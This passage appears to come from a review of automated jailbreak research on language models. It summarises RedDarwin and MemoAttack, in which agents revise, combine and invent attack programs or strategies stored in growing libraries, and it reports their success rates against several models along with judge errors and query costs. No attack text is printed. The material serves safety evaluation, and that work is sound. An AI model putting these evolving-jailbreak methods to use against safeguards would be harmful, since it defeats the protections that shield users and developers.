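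Correcting for false positives lowered the success rate of Best-of-N sampling the most. In one comparison, its rate went from the highest to the lowest. This doesn't undermine the original Best-of-N results, because people checked those. According to the human raters, flagged replies did not become more harmful as the attacks progressed. Using several judges didn't solve the problem of false positives, because on some requests nearly all the judges agreed and were wrong. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged replies per request before counting a success.

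### Letting the space grow

If every prompt in the search space fails, the program can expand the space by adding new ones. This reduces approximation error while keeping the information gained from earlier prompts.

*RedDarwin* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) started with a library of 47 published attacks, each written as a program. A coding agent revised single attacks, combined pairs and invented new ones. It tested each candidate on 50 AdvBench requests against four models, read the results and tried again. A revised or combined attack joined the library only if it beat the attack or attacks it came from, and an invented one only if it beat similar attacks. Of the agent's 72 candidates, 65 joined.

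Revision improved 44 of the 47 original attacks and raised their average success rate from 18.8% to 47.3%. The researchers then froze the library and tested a selection on 50 new requests from StrongREJECT. On three models not used in development, the best of the new attacks averaged 64.6% success, compared with 37.5% for the best of the originals. For some attacks, success on the development models was a poor predictor of success on other models. One attack's success rate fell from 96.5% on the development models to 12% on Gemini 3.8 Flash.

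In a further test, coding agents could choose attacks from the library and modify them, with ten target queries per request. One agent succeeded on 100% of requests against GPT-5.6 Sol, 92% against Claude Sonnet 5 and 80% against Gemini 3.8 Flash. FAR.AI failed to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the two results are consistent because Ma and colleagues could use a different attack for each request.

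The library's growth accounted for part of this success. On 20 requests to Gemini, the same agent succeeded on 25% with no library, 50% with the original attacks and 75% with the full library. The gain from the original attacks to the full library is only five requests, so its size is uncertain. Judge error was modest, at least on single replies. In a sample of 100, the judge counted 47 successes and two people counted 42 and 45.

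*Evolving Skill-Structured Attack Memory Enhances LLM Jailbreaking* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes MemoAttack, a program whose library grows while it attacks. Each entry stores a strategy, examples and a record of its results. At each step, the program reuses, alters or invents an entry, then has a language model write the prompt. New entries go through a trial period, and the program retires those that stop working. It also merges near-duplicates so evidence about one strategy isn't split between several entries.

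The full method succeeded on 93.3% of 150 requests against Qwen3.5. The rate was 86.0% with a fixed memory, which had no altered or invented entries, and 72.0% with no memory. The fixed memory therefore accounted for 14 of the roughly 21 percentage points gained, and altering or inventing entries added about seven.

### What growth costs

RedDarwin's ten-query limit doesn't count the queries used to build its library. Ma and colleagues don't give the total number of target queries, but testing 72 candidates once on 50 requests and four models takes 14,400 attack runs, and testing the 47 originals takes another 9,400. Together, that is about 159 runs for each of the 150 combinations of request and model in the ten-query test, and a run can take several queries. The total must be higher because the agent retested candidates as it improved them. Developing one candidate also took an average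 of 156 language model calls and nearly seven hours.

Building MemoAttack's starting memory took 1,145 attempts. Each proposed prompt counts as an attempt, even if the program rejects it before sending it.

| Requests attacked | Attempts per request, excluding start-up | Attempts per request, including start-up | Start-up share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 19.7 | 42.6 | 54% |
| 100 | 18.5 | 30.0 | 38% |
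| 400 | 14.2 | 17.0 | 17% |

The average fell as the memory improved, but all these requests went to one model. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether a memory built on one target helps against another, so a tester may have to start by building a new memory for each model.

Growth also makes results harder to compare. The program attacks its four-hundredth request with a better library than its first, so the order of requests can affect which ones succeed. If a tester runs the search on model A and then on model B without resetting it, B is attacked with a better library and may look less safe for that reason alone. Freezing the library before each comparison, as Ma and colleagues did for their test of selected attacks, removes this problem but also stops the growth. A failed search is then evidence only about that version of the library, and the tester has to repeat the search when the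 library changes.
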